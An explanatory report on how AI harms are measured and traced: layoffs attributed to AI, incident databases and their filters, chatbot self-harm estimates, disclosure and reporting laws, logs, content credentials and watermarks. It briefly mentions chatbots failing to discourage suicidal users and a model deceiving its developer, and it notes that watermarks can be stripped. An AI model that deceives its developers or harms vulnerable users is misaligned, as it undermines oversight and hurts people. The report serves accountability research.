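### Job cuts and the reasons employers give

The most widely quoted figures on job losses come from employers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for November 2026 at 75,321. Employers attributed 28 percent of these cuts to AI, according to Inland News Today (*November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). From January through November, they cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21 percent of the total, according to the Chinese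 financial site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

That figure counts the job cuts that employers attributed to AI, and employers can blame AI for cuts it didn't cause or give another reason for cuts it did. Cuts attributed to AI rose 160 percent from the year before, while total announced cuts fell 41 percent. The overall fall doesn't show that AI eliminated no jobs, since much of it came from government, where cuts dropped 92 percent.

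Executives have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because investors may prefer a company that is modernising to one that hired too many people or is losing customers. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) calls this "AI washing" and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that it happens. It is uncertain whether this helps the share price. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a study in which the shares of 56 percent of companies that announced layoffs fell over the following months. But a fair test would compare companies that blamed AI with similar companies that gave another reason.

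Executives also have reasons to deny that AI replaced workers, such as avoiding public anger and protecting the morale of remaining staff. Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026) reports that an Axios review in August 2026 found leaders at Etsy, Patreon and Microsoft denying that AI had directly replaced workers, though they said it was changing skills or how people worked.

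Some job cuts may follow from what executives expect AI to do. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that some companies are cutting jobs anyway. If a company dismisses 500 people because it wrongly believes that software can replace them, AI is in a sense a but-for cause, since they would still have jobs without that belief, but the blame belongs to the executives who acted on it.

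### Young workers who were never hired

Payroll data don't depend on what employers choose to say. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month through June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent after November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in other occupations. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

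The gap came from employers hiring fewer young people. Dismissals did not rise, so the gap does not appear in announcements of job cuts. If AI is the cause, the people harmed include 23-year-olds who applied for jobs and heard nothing, and none of them can know whether there would have been a vacancy without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap hardly changed when they accounted for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates or for remote work, and it persisted when they excluded technology firms. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with tasks, which is the kind of specificity Hill looked for.

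Education was harder to rule out as an explanation. With no controls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a decline of about 18 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for interest rates, education and remote work together reduced it to about 5 percent, with so much uncertainty that both zero and 18 percent remain possible. The market for graduates could have weakened for some other reason. AI could also be good at what people learn in college, in which case controlling for education removes part of the real effect. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not present them as estimates of what AI caused.

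A more direct test is to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent on the earnings or hours of workers who used chatbots.

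This is good evidence against blaming the adopting firms for the Danish decline, at least up to December 2024, when the records end. AI systems have improved greatly since then. A firm might also stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt AI later or because its customers now do the work themselves with a chatbot, and a comparison between adopters and non-adopters would miss both. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger which found that junior hiring did slow inside firms that adopted AI. That study inferred adoption from job advertisements, and Humlum and Vestergaard question how well advertisements reflect actual use.

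Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used US government data to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. Young workers in exposed industries had a relative decline of about 16 percent by the end of 2025. The same calculation gives about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–09 recession, so downturns can produce a decline of this size without generative AI. But older workers in exposed industries also lost ground in those earlier periods, and apparently did not this time.

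These studies make it plausible that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in the United States, but they can't show by how much. They give little support to the claim that it has already caused mass unemployment. The 142,393 announced cuts don't set a minimum or a maximum for the number of jobs lost to AI, because some of those cuts would have happened anyway and the count leaves out every job that an employer never advertised.

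### Planning the comparison in advance

Much of this uncertainty arises because researchers have to reconstruct a comparison after everyone has started using AI. A company can create a much better comparison by introducing a tool in stages. Suppose an insurer has 20 offices that each handle 120 valid claims a month. It picks ten at random to start using the tool in January, and the others start in July. By the end of June, each group has decided 7,200 valid claims. If head office cuts the time allowed per file in March, the change affects both groups, so the insurer won't mistake its effect for the tool's. In practice, the insurer would need more than 6,700 claims per group, because claims from one office share managers and habits and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated claims.

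A staggered rollout allows comparisons between offices only until the last office gets the tool. To learn about later versions, the insurer could continue to have reviewers decide a random 1 percent of claims without the tool. If every insurer did this, the sample would include 10,000 valid claims a year, enough for a yearly comparison. Some claimants would get a worse process than others, but nobody would know in advance which process was worse. By checking which claims in the sample the tool would have flagged, insurers could also begin to separate the refusals it causes from those it prevents.

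A held-back group can't capture effects that spread beyond the people who use a system. Reviewers who rely on the tool for most files may get worse at judging the rest, which would raise the error rate in the held-back group and make the tool look better than it is. Similarly, a firm that gives AI to half its staff learns very little about what happens to graduates looking for work elsewhere.

Outside researchers usually depend on what companies agree to share. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got their records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample has too few small firms and too many workers in exposed occupations to be typical of the country. Meng and Chen used public data, which show that young people's employment fell but not what individual employers decided. They call for employer-level records of hiring, replacement and dismissals. In Denmark, the national statistics office linked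 the survey to official records, so the researchers did not need each employer's cooperation.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. It doesn't cover an insurer's claims system. A similar rule could require insurers to share only modest data, without claimants' names: the date of each change to the system, which claims went through it, and the results of an independent recheck of a random sample.

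## What incident reports capture and what they miss

Insurers and AI companies rarely share data of that kind, so researchers and regulators rely heavily on incident reports, which mostly describe single events in which an AI system appears to have done harm. Two public databases collect these reports. Volunteers submit them, mainly as news stories, to the AI Incident Database, whose editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news articles. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. Both capture only a fraction of the harm AI systems do, and some of their entries may blame AI wrongly.

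### From a refusal letter to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe five filters a harm must pass through to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, and a database has to include the report. An injury from a robot arm gets through easily, because coworkers see it, nobody doubts which machine did it, and the employer probably has to record it.

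In the insurance example, the screening tools cause 10,000 extra wrongful refusals a year. The shares below are invented, but they show how quickly the losses multiply.

1. Detection: one claimant in ten realises that the claim was valid, and the rest assume they misread the policy. That leaves 1,000.
2. Attribution: the letter does not mention a tool, so only one in twenty of these claimants suspects software. That leaves 50.
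3. Recording: half of them complain in writing, and the others give up after a phone call. That leaves 25.
4. Disclosure: the insurer pays most of those who complain, and people who have their money seldom call a journalist. One in five does, which leaves 5.
5. Capture: one of the five stories appears in a newspaper, and a volunteer submits it. That leaves 1.

If the robot-arm injury had a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, it would have a 59 percent chance of getting in. One of these refusals has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

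The filters also let in mistakes. The other 40,000 wrongful refusals produce identical letters, so at the same rates they would add four more entries to the database. Four of the five entries blaming the tools would then be wrong.

Reporting rates can be very low even when victims know what happened to them. Mengesha and colleagues cite research using surveys from 2005 to 2017, which suggests that about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation.

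Sudden, novel events reported in English have an advantage at almost every stage of becoming a recorded incident. A chatbot's shocking reply, for example, spreads on social media within hours, and the company issues a statement confirming that its product was involved. Novelty helps because the databases depend on what journalists find interesting, and journalists lose interest in a failure after many similar ones. Most of the databases' sources are also in English. The AI Incident Database relies on a small group of 123 named contributors for 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of them submit articles they happen to read. Slow harms to poor people in countries with little technology journalism are at a disadvantage at each of these points.

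A harm that passes all five filters still has to fit the database's definition of an incident. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). A rise in wrongful refusals from 4 to 5 percent is hardly sudden. The paper also lists counting the harm from one model that affects many people as an unsolved problem. The extra refusals could be counted as one incident, three (one for each vendor) or 10,000.

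### What a rising count can mean

The number of reports depends on exposure (how many people could have been harmed, or how many decisions or conversations could have caused harm), on the harm per exposure, and on the share of harms that people report. If newspapers cover AI twice as much, the number of reports can double even if the harm stays the same.

Driverless cars in the United States show how exposure affects incident counts. Their operators have to report certain crashes to the federal safety agency, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from industry figures, but the estimate would have to be far too high to reverse the result.

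To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. For the insurers, the question might be how many valid claims they wrongly refuse each year among those that go through a screening tool. Researchers then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. They use direct measurements where available, combine partial sources otherwise, and ask experts as a last resort. The trends in harm and exposure together give one of four trajectories.

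| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Researchers may also abstain, and should if experts cannot agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. Campaigners had documented ten American cases up to 2024, but nobody keeps a full count of how often state and local police use the technology. Abstaining avoids the common mistake of treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred.

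The trajectories leave out the size of the harm, so a "mitigating" harm can be very large and still growing. They also compare one period of AI use with the next rather than comparing AI with whatever it replaced. If wrongful refusals rose to 5 percent when the tools arrived and then stayed there, there would be no trend to classify, even though the tools would still be costing 10,000 people a year their money. Detecting that harm requires a comparison group.

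### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main case study, Mengesha and colleagues ask how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in Americans who sought support for them. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations in those entries rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

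Two entries produced almost all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Neither described an individual event. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. A journalist looking for a 2025 figure could therefore find one as low as three or one above 100,000.

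For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used figures that OpenAI had published. About 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that rate to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot and got about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI had also tested how often its models' replies in these conversations fell short of its own standards. The researchers put the share at about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that. They estimated that replies fell short in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

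The total rose, but the rate fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, giving that label a weight of 59 percent, compared with 32 percent for "unclassifiable" and 10 percent for "escalating".

The long calculation makes the fall in the rate look better supported than it is. The researchers estimated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies, so the number of conversations cancels out when they divide harm by exposure. The rate therefore depends only on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI had also tested its models on especially difficult conversations, so the 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones. The estimate also counts bad replies rather than deaths or injuries, so it doesn't show how many people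 the chatbots harmed.

### Incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 public reports of AI harming, or plausibly endangering, someone under 18, including 1,143 from the OECD monitor. They gave each incident one code for the harm to the child, one for any wider harm, and one for the main failure behind it.

Harms to dignity or identity were the largest group, with 475 incidents, of which 316 involved sexualised depictions. Psychological harms followed with 409. The main failure was a technical fault in the model in only 196 incidents (15 percent), while 779 (59 percent) involved how people or organisations had designed, deployed or governed the product. In one case, a school's weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him.

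These figures can't show that developers' models are seldom at fault. When several failures contributed to a harm, the coders recorded only the one closest to it, the same preference for the nearest cause that distorts blame elsewhere. They also did not record who developed or deployed each system. The coders agreed only modestly on the type of failure (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional.

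The study also shows how reports miss slow harm. The coders had a category for children becoming desensitised, but no incidents fell into it. In one of the best-known cases, a 14-year-old killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and the coders recorded it as a loss of life. A teenager who had the same conversations and gradually withdrew from friends would probably not be in the data. Jiao and colleagues warn that their percentages reflect what gets reported, not what happens to children most often.

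### What companies tell investors

Outsiders see little of the harm, so companies might be expected to disclose more of it. *Whose Risks Count?* tests this using company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. For each of 1,901 incidents, the paper checks whether the company that provided or deployed the system had named the type of risk involved, from a list of 24, before the incident or in its next filing. A language model did most of the coding and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100.

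In half of the incidents, the company never named the risk in its filings. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2 percent of "social system harms", which include disinformation and damage to the supply of reliable news. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

Companies that list many risks will cover some incidents by luck. To measure this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. Companies had named the risk in advance for 1 percent of social system harms, compared with the 29 percent expected by chance.

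The share of incidents whose risk never appeared in a filing fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but coverage of social system harms hardly improved. The matching is lenient and counts even a general warning that AI can make mistakes as disclosure. The sample excludes privately held companies such as OpenAI. A company that leaves out a risk has not necessarily broken the law.

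The researchers suggest that companies mention a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. This would explain the insurance example. An insurer saves money on every wrongful refusal that nobody challenges, so its investors have little to worry about until claimants or a regulator make the refusals expensive.

### Who has to report

Laws in Europe and the United States require some developers to report incidents to the authorities.

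| Duty | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force |
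| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

It is unclear whether Article 73, the EU AI Act's rule on incident reporting, applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the delay became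 law, included incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers planned to postpone.

The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, which supports the argument that it applies on its original schedule. But the text postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a developer could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to report on.

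The duty under Article 55 is clearer, but developers of general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

Probably none of the four duties would cover the insurers' screening tools. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not refusing claims. Even if claim refusals were listed, one refused payout would rarely amount to serious harm, unless the tool discriminated in a way that breached fundamental rights. Under *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer must report once it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. With an excess fraction of 20 percent, a vendor could argue that its tool probably didn't cause any particular refusal.

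California's definition is narrower. It covers deaths or injuries that follow from the theft of a model or from loss of control over it, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. If a frontier model slightly worsened millions of decisions, the harm would not qualify, however large the total. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the definition improves on the European one by including cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has yet been harmed.

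None of these laws was written to measure how common a harm is. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the American laws do not require public disclosure either. A pattern of harm across several companies could therefore stay hidden even if every company complied with them.

### Near misses in aviation

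In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread safety warnings. Pilots, controllers and others report to NASA, the space agency, because they might not trust the aviation regulator, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares or publishes a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes.

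Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI. In the insurance example, a near miss occurs whenever a reviewer spots a false flag and approves the claim. Nobody loses money, so no claimant complains and no journalist writes about it. If reviewers reported these cases, the vendor could learn which valid claims its tool wrongly flags. But reviewers who have a target for agreeing with the tool have good reason not to report them, so the reports would have to go to someone other than their manager.

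### Pooled complaints in drug safety

After thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects around 1960, Britain and other countries began collecting reports of suspected side effects. Doctors don't have to prove that the drug was responsible. Statisticians look for a drug whose reports mention some reaction unusually often, using measures such as the proportional reporting ratio:

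PRR = (share of reports about this drug that mention the reaction) / (share of reports about all other drugs that mention it)

An insurance ombudsman could use the same method. Suppose it receives 1,000 complaints about claims that one vendor's tool had screened, and 200 of them are about refusals for missing documents that the claimant had sent. Among 9,000 complaints about other claims, 450 are about the same problem. The problem appears in 20 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, a ratio of 4. One common rule in drug safety is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the result passes a basic statistical test.

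This avoids the attribution filter, because claimants don't need to suspect software or know that it exists. The ombudsman only needs to know which tool screened each claim, which insurers would have to log, and not how many claims each tool handled. But if all three vendors had built their tools on the same faulty model, the complaint would be equally common across the tools and the ratio would stay close to 1.

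### Publicity, candour and proof

Publicity can create a pattern in complaints. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid medicine used in New Zealand changed the tablet's inactive ingredients. The authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years. Over the next 18 months, amid heavy media coverage, they received more than 1,400, although tests found that the new tablets contained the right amount of the hormone. A front-page story about AI in insurance could have a similar effect, since anyone with a refusal letter would have a new explanation for it. Investigators should check when complaints arrived and give more weight to those that came before the news coverage.

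Another objection is that people stop reporting when reports lead to blame. The European Commission has tried to reassure developers of general-purpose models that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may not reassure a company if victims' lawyers would learn from its report what to look for. Article 73 could even discourage a company from investigating thoroughly, because the company must report immediately once it establishes a likely link between its AI system and the incident. The outer deadline, however, runs from when the company learns of the incident.

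Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a study finding that injuries at American mines fell after their operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. The two findings are compatible if the law doesn't protect everyone in the same way. A reviewer who admits to having approved a false flag needs confidentiality, but an insurer doesn't need it for its yearly total of wrongful refusals. Publishing that total would put pressure on the people who set the time limits.

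Like the complaints about breast implants, reports about AI can't prove what caused a harm by themselves. The ombudsman's ratio of 4 might mean that the vendor's tool loses documents, or that the insurers who bought it have a bad upload page. To find out which, the ombudsman could ask those insurers to recheck a random sample of refused claims and to run the same files through a different tool.

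## Records that trace a harm back to a system

An ombudsman can compare complaints across vendors only if someone recorded which tool screened each insurance claim. To link an outcome to a system, an investigator also needs records of the tool's version and settings, the input, the output, what people did next, what else they could have done, and who controlled each part. These records are called provenance.

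| Question about a refused claim | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which tool screened the claim? | The model's name and exact version, with the time |
| Had the insurer set it to flag more claims than the vendor advised? | The settings in force that day, and who last changed them |
| Did the tool receive the document the claimant sent? | The file as the tool received it |
| Did the tool flag the claim? | Its output, with any score or stated reason |
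| Did the reviewer read the file? | When she opened it, which attachments she opened and when she signed |
| Could she have decided otherwise? | The choices on her screen, her time limit, her target for agreeing with the tool |
| Who could have prevented the mistake? | Contracts, test results, and approvals for buying and configuring the tool |
| Would she have refused the claim without the tool? | None |

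Logs record only what happened, so they can't show whether a reviewer would have refused a claim without the tool. A perfect log might show that the tool flagged a claim at 10:40 and the reviewer refused it at 10:42, but she might have refused it anyway after misreading the policy. To answer that question, investigators need to compare these decisions with ones that reviewers made without the tool.

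Good records let an investigator test the tool itself. Suppose an insurer wrongly refused 16,000 claims that the tool had flagged, and kept the files, the settings and the version of the model. An investigator could rerun those files at the setting the vendor advised. If 9,000 of the flags disappeared, the insurer's setting would be a but-for cause of those flags, and the vendor would have a good answer to anyone who blamed its design for them. The rerun would not show how many of those 9,000 claims the insurer would have refused even without a flag.

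### Event logs

An event log is a file where software adds a dated entry for each event, such as a flag, a signature or a change of settings. If every entry includes the insurance claim number, an investigator can combine the vendor's log with the insurer's and put the events in order.

The software can make tampering visible by calculating a short digital fingerprint, or hash, from each entry and the hash before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate every later hash to hide the change. The company running the log could do that, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. This still won't reveal events that nobody logged.

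A log can show what a tool returned without showing why. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Rerunning the file through the same model is the best way to check it, but this only works while that model exists. If a vendor replaces its model every three months and deletes the old one, the file can be rerun for three months at most.

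The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these and other high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The claims tools would probably fall outside both the logging duties and the duty to report incidents.

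Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a harm is diffuse. If an insurer adopted a tool in January, kept each log for the minimum period and compared the tool's error rates the following January, it would have lost the logs from the first six months.

### Signed content credentials

Companies keep the logs of the AI systems they run, but people share the pictures and videos those systems produce elsewhere. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to such files.

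1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes statements about the file, such as what made it and whether AI was involved. This set of statements is the manifest.
2. The program adds a hash of the file, which ties the manifest to that file.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company or device.
4. The recipient's software, called a validator, checks the signature, the certificate and the hash.

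A valid result should mean that the key holder signed those statements and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. It doesn't mean that the statements are true. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the standard fails to guarantee even the narrower claim about signing and changes. Someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still accepted the signature while another rejected it, and neither reported the revocation.

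Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced timestamps without detection. They were able to change the GPS location in a photograph from a Google phone because the phone leaves the location outside the protected part. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had altered it. Because lawsuits often take years, this is a serious weakness for evidence.

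Most credentials never reach a validator. Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip them out, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so a missing credential proves nothing. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes C2PA's partial remedy, which is to add an invisible watermark or keep a fingerprint of the content so that software can find a copy of the credential stored elsewhere.

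The news site Indicator has measured how often social platforms label AI content. Its first audit, *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, found that five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67 percent, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Some of the failures occurred because the platforms' labelling systems were incompatible. Meta marks its AI images in a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently don't check, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*.

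### Statistical watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive copying that removes metadata. One well-known method for text uses a secret key and the previous word to choose a random half of the vocabulary, called the "green" words. The model is slightly more likely to choose green words as it writes, and a detector with the same key counts them.

A 200-word passage written by a person should contain about 100 green words (the words the watermark favors) by chance. If each word is an independent draw, an unmarked passage has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of containing 130 or more. Paraphrasing a watermarked passage could lower its count from 130 to 110, a level that about 9 percent of unmarked passages would reach or exceed. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that computer code is harder to watermark than stories because the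 model has fewer acceptable words to choose from.

False matches are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to assign blame. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested schemes including OpenAI's textGrain and SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude. In the worst cases, detectors set to flag 1 percent of unmarked content flagged more than 40 percent. On Python code, SynthID exceeded its target rate with every key tested.

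They identify two causes. Many schemes guarantee the error rate only as an average over all possible keys. If 90 percent of keys never flag human writing and the other 10 percent flag a tenth of it, the average is 1 percent, but a company that picks one of the bad keys will wrongly flag 10 percent of the human writing it checks. The second cause affects SynthID, whose threshold comes from a sample of unmarked text and can be badly wrong for text unlike that sample.

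For schemes with the first problem, Dao and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence. A company aiming for 1 percent could flag a text only when the calculated chance of a false match is below 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. The average false-match rate over all keys is then at most 1 in 40,000, so no more than 0.5 percent of keys can have a rate above 0.5 percent. This stricter threshold misses somewhat more marked text and can't fix SynthID's calibration. OpenAI's detector is not public, so the researchers rebuilt it from a technical report. The live version may behave differently.

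*TextSeal* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with a watermark that kept to its stated error rate on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages. That is reassuring for encyclopedia prose but is little help to a programmer accused of submitting AI-written code, because the error rate on code may differ. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 programs come from a watermarked model and the detector catches 900 of them. If it also flags 1 percent of the 9,000 human programs, that adds 90 false matches, and 91 percent of all its matches are right. If it flags 40 percent of them, there are 3,600 false matches, and only 20 percent of all its matches are right.

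Images have more room to hide a watermark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a test of 200 images from an OpenAI generator posted on X in April 2026. OpenAI's tool found the SynthID watermark in 36 of them and in none of the non-AI images. All 36 dated from 25 April or later, which suggests that OpenAI had only just begun adding the mark. Even a reliable detector would have missed the earlier images. People can also try to remove a watermark, for example by having another model regenerate the picture. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) reports that researchers have not yet thoroughly tested some kinds of watermark against such attacks.

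A watermark detector can't identify AI output that was never marked, and anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, can usually leave the watermark out. If investigators assume that unmarked content was made by a person, they will miss the people most determined to hide their use of AI, and blame may fall on the companies that mark their output.

Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI content is in circulation than to judging single items, much as epidemiologists test sewage to track a disease. If a detector catches 80 percent of marked articles, wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, and flags 12 percent of a news site's articles, the marked share is about (12 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 14 percent. If it wrongly flags 5 percent instead, the estimate falls to 9 percent. The estimate leaves out content from models that don't watermark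 their output, but it would let researchers track exposure over time.

Evidence that people were exposed to a system's output does not prove that the output harmed them. A perfect label on a political article would identify the system that wrote it without showing whether the article changed any votes. Velez and colleagues could see everything their covert chatbot wrote, but they still needed comparison groups to find out whether it had changed anyone's mind.

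### What the marking laws require

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed the accompanying code of practice by August.

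California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August and was amended on 30 September. It now applies to any generative system the public can use in California, regardless of how many users it has, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Where technically feasible, the provider must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer a free tool for checking content. The Act does not require marks in text. From January 2027 large platforms must detect and display provenance data, and from 2028 camera makers must support it, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Public officials can seek $5,000 per violation per day, but private individuals cannot sue under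 the Act.

Early compliance was poor. In August, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that seven of 13 companies had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) had earlier found adequate watermarking in 38 percent of 50 image generators.

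Neither marking law would help the refused claimants, because a screening tool produces a flag rather than a picture or an article. If a language model also drafted the refusal letter, a watermark might identify the model that wrote it, but not whoever decided to refuse the claim.

### Identifiers for AI agents

An AI agent can make payments, send messages or change files, and the victim may see only that the action came from some account. If a customer gives an agent his bank login, its payments look like his own. An agent identifier would distinguish the agent's payments from the customer's.

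1. A trusted body checks who is responsible for the agent and issues it a signed credential.
2. The agent presents the credential whenever it asks a bank or website to do something.
3. The bank or website verifies the signature and logs the credential with the request.
4. After a harm, an investigator uses the log to find the responsible party.

A credential attached to a request would prove that something holding that credential made the request. A thief could use a stolen credential to direct blame at its owner, and a registered company might have no money or staff. Agents without credentials would remain untraceable unless banks and websites refused to deal with them.

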